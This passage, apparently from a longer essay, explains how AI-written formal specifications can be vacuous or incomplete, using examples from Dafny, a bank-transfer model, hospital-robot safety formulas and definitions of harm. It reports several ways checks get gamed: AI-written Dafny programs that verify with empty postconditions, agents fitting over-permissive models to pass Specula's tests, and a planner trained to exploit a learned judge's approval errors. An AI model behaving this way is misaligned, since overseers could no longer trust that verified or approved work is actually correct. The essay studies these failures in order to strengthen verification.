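Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens when a language model writes both the program and its specification. They reproduced a published system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the program's answer was right.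 Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. The other 3.4 per cent had postconditions that did not, though some of these may still have stated something useful.

The team's own system requires every component to refer to such a specification. Even so, between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies this specification.

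Published success rates depend heavily on who supplies the specification. In DafnyBench, the programs and specifications are given, and the AI fills in missing hints for the verifier. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports solving 92.7 per cent of the benchmark's 782 tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89 per cent for the best single model in an earlier evaluation and 96 per cent for all models combined. When Vempaty and colleagues' system had to produce a complete verified solution from a problem description, it succeeded in 7.8 per cent of attempts on a set of competition problems. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the source of the specification explains only part of this gap.

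### How to test a specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts from the problem that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Developers can test a program against its specification, but they usually have nothing written down to test the specification against. Even "remove duplicates from this list" has two meanings. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user might want 1, 2, 3, 4 and another might want 1, 3, 4.

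Lahiri's solution is to use examples of correct behaviour to measure two properties. A specification is *sound* for a set of examples if it accepts every correct output. It is *complete* to the extent that it rejects outputs that someone has deliberately changed, or *mutated*. (Soundness here concerns a specification, whereas a sound rule never derives a false conclusion.)

Take a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated the following AI-written specification as strong:

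- everything in the result appears in both lists;
- the result contains no repetitions.

For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3, which the specification accepts. Mutating this answer gives a quick test:

| Mutated output | Does the specification reject it? |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | Yes, because 5 is not in both lists |
| 2, 2, 3 | Yes, because 2 is repeated |
| 2 | No |
| Empty list | No |

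The specification doesn't require the program to find *all* the common elements, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The reviewers missed this flaw, but an automated test found it. The fix is to change "everything in the result appears in both lists" to "an element is in the result exactly when it appears in both lists".

An engineer can also apply this idea to whole programs by writing a few that are obviously wrong and checking whether the specification excludes them. A program that does nothing is a useful first candidate, and it would have exposed the gap in the vancomycin specification.

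Model checkers can generate test cases that nobody thought of. While preparing TLAPS-Bench, Cheng, Tang and colleagues found 46 problems in existing specifications, most of which had already been heavily model-checked. In MongoDB's specification, a transaction could go through two routers that read the data as of different times. Earlier checks missed this because they used only one router.

Specula has to check its models against both the real system's behavior and the requirements, because AI agents tend to fit a model to whatever evidence they have. The tool records what the real system does and checks that the model allows it. An agent could pass this test with a model that lets servers vote for any candidate, since that model allows every real election along with many illegal ones. But a model that permits illegal votes should violate the requirements. The requirements can also be wrong.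 Under the usual textbook rule, a database must store an entry on disk before reporting it as committed, but MongoDB has a faster setting that waits only until the entry is in memory. Specula's agent worked out from the code's history that this was deliberate. Inferring intentions from code is risky, however, because a mistake in the code can become part of the specification.

When the available evidence can't settle what a program should do, someone has to ask the user. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs that give different outputs. It then shows the user one such input with a proposed output, and the user says whether the output is right, without having to read any formulas. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

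### A bank transfer that conserves money

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, tried to rely almost entirely on the specification. He described an online bank in English and simple mathematics, had ChatGPT criticise the description and write the program, and never read the code line by line. The central requirement was that transfers never change the total amount of money. The proof is that a transfer subtracts an amount from one account and adds the same amount to another, so the total stays the same. When he added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but the requirement and its proof did not change.

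Farchi also asked ChatGPT what a test run would have to include for "no violation" to be a meaningful result. It listed five things, including failed transfers, scheduled transfers at every stage, and several transfers in one step. These conditions guard against a requirement that holds only because nothing in the test could have broken it.

ChatGPT then translated the description into the formal language Z and left out the rule that the person making a transfer must own the source account. Under that specification, a customer could empty a stranger's account. Farchi found the omission by reading the specification. The proof did not expose it, because a theft also leaves the total amount of money unchanged.

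The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the source and target accounts differ, which the specification doesn't require. If a customer transfers money from an account to itself, the formula gives that account two new balances, one lower by f and one higher by f. Farchi checked the proof by reading it, but a theorem prover would have required a proof that the accounts differ.

Farchi states explicitly that nothing proves that the Python program refines the specification, which is the largest gap in his method. He checked the invariant with assertions as the program ran, and it always held, but this covers only the runs he tried. The seL4 team, in contrast, proved the step from specification to code in detail. Farchi can replace his code without redoing any proofs, but his proofs also don't rule out errors in that code.

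### Specifications about people

A specification for a hospital robot has to refer to patients, who are not data in the program as balances are in a bank's software. Dalrymple and colleagues place safety specifications on a scale from none at all up to explicit formal statements. In between, developers can train a model on people's judgements of what is acceptable, or write a formula and leave some of its terms to a trained model.

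Formulas with learned terms are likely to be common, because they let engineers write the logic by hand and leave the recognition to a network. Barke and Murali include terms defined in natural language or by a combination of logic and learning in their agenda for AI agents. For the robot, such a formula might be:

at every moment, if near(image), then speed ≤ 0.5 metres per second.

Here *near* is a network meant to detect a person within two metres. Engineers can prove that the robot obeys the formula, and the proof will hold whatever the network outputs. How well the formula protects people depends on how often *near* is wrong. If it misses one person in 10,000 and the robot meets 1,000 people a day, the robot will pass someone too fast about once every ten days without violating its specification.

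The danger is greater when an AI searches for actions that the learned term will approve. Suppose a model judges plans and mistakenly approves one in every 1,000 harmful ones. That may be acceptable if harmful plans are rare. But if a planner submits 1,000 harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A planner trained to get plans approved could succeed much more often than one submitting plans at random. The error rate measured on ordinary plans is then weak evidence about the plans that the system will carry out.

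"Harm" is difficult to define even for someone with perfect sensors. One natural definition is that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been otherwise. Consider two drugs for an illness that kills 50 of every 100 untreated patients:

| | Would have died untreated | Would have lived untreated | Survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Saves 30 of 50 | Harms nobody | 80 |
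| Drug B | Saves all 50 | Kills 20 of 50 | 80 |

Both drugs carry the same probability of death, so a limit on that probability can't distinguish them. They differ under the definition of harm, because only drug B kills people who would have lived without it. Applying the definition requires a world model that describes what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. No trial can observe this, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and both drugs would give the same survival figures.

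Comparing the robot's action with doing nothing also misses some harms. If a robot fails to deliver a patient's insulin, the definition counts no harm, because the patient is no worse off than if the robot had done nothing. If two robots knock over the same patient and either would have done it alone, the definition counts no harm by either robot, because the patient would have fallen even if one of them had done nothing. Engineers can fix the definition for each case, for example by comparing the robot with one that does its job properly, but someone has to write down and justify each fix. For now it is easier to specify physical conditions that usually prevent harm, such as speed limits and minimum distances.

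### Dickson, Omohundro and the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs about AI in the physical world will stay weak. Programs consist of symbols with exact rules, so proofs about them can be exact. Physics, chemistry and biology offer no comparable rules for whole organisms or cities, and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use such rules. Dickson therefore expects guarantees about rough approximations at best, and doubts that AI will change this before dangerous systems arrive.

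Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark in 2023, disagreed. He replied that engineers can make systems safe without predicting everything, by choosing designs that are simple to reason about and leaving margins for what they don't know. He also argued that AI will make the proofs themselves much easier to produce.

Omohundro has turned out to be right about the cost of proofs. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis about two years after the exchange, and it can establish properties of real distributed systems for about the price of a lunch. But these results are all in mathematics and software, where Dickson had already accepted that proofs work.

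On design, the evidence partly supports both Omohundro and Dickson. The theorems about crosswind and braking hold for any wind and any driver within stated limits, so nobody has to predict the weather or the traffic. They use margins of the kind Omohundro had in mind, but they depend on a few physical quantities with known limits. The proof for vancomycin treats a patient's body as a single volume of blood, the sort of rough approximation that Dickson predicted. No list of margins exists yet for questions such as whether a newly designed molecule is safe to release. ARIA's decision to drop its call for physical applications does not settle the matter, because the agency gave a different reason.

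Dalrymple and colleagues defended their approach on the grounds that it at least writes down the assumptions every safety method needs. Recent experience shows that engineers can correct written assumptions. Farchi could restore the missing ownership rule because the contract was there to read, and 35 of the 46 problems found during the work on TLAPS-Bench have been fixed. But writing an assumption down helps only if someone examines it. Many experts read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but perhaps none has yet read the equally explicit 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.
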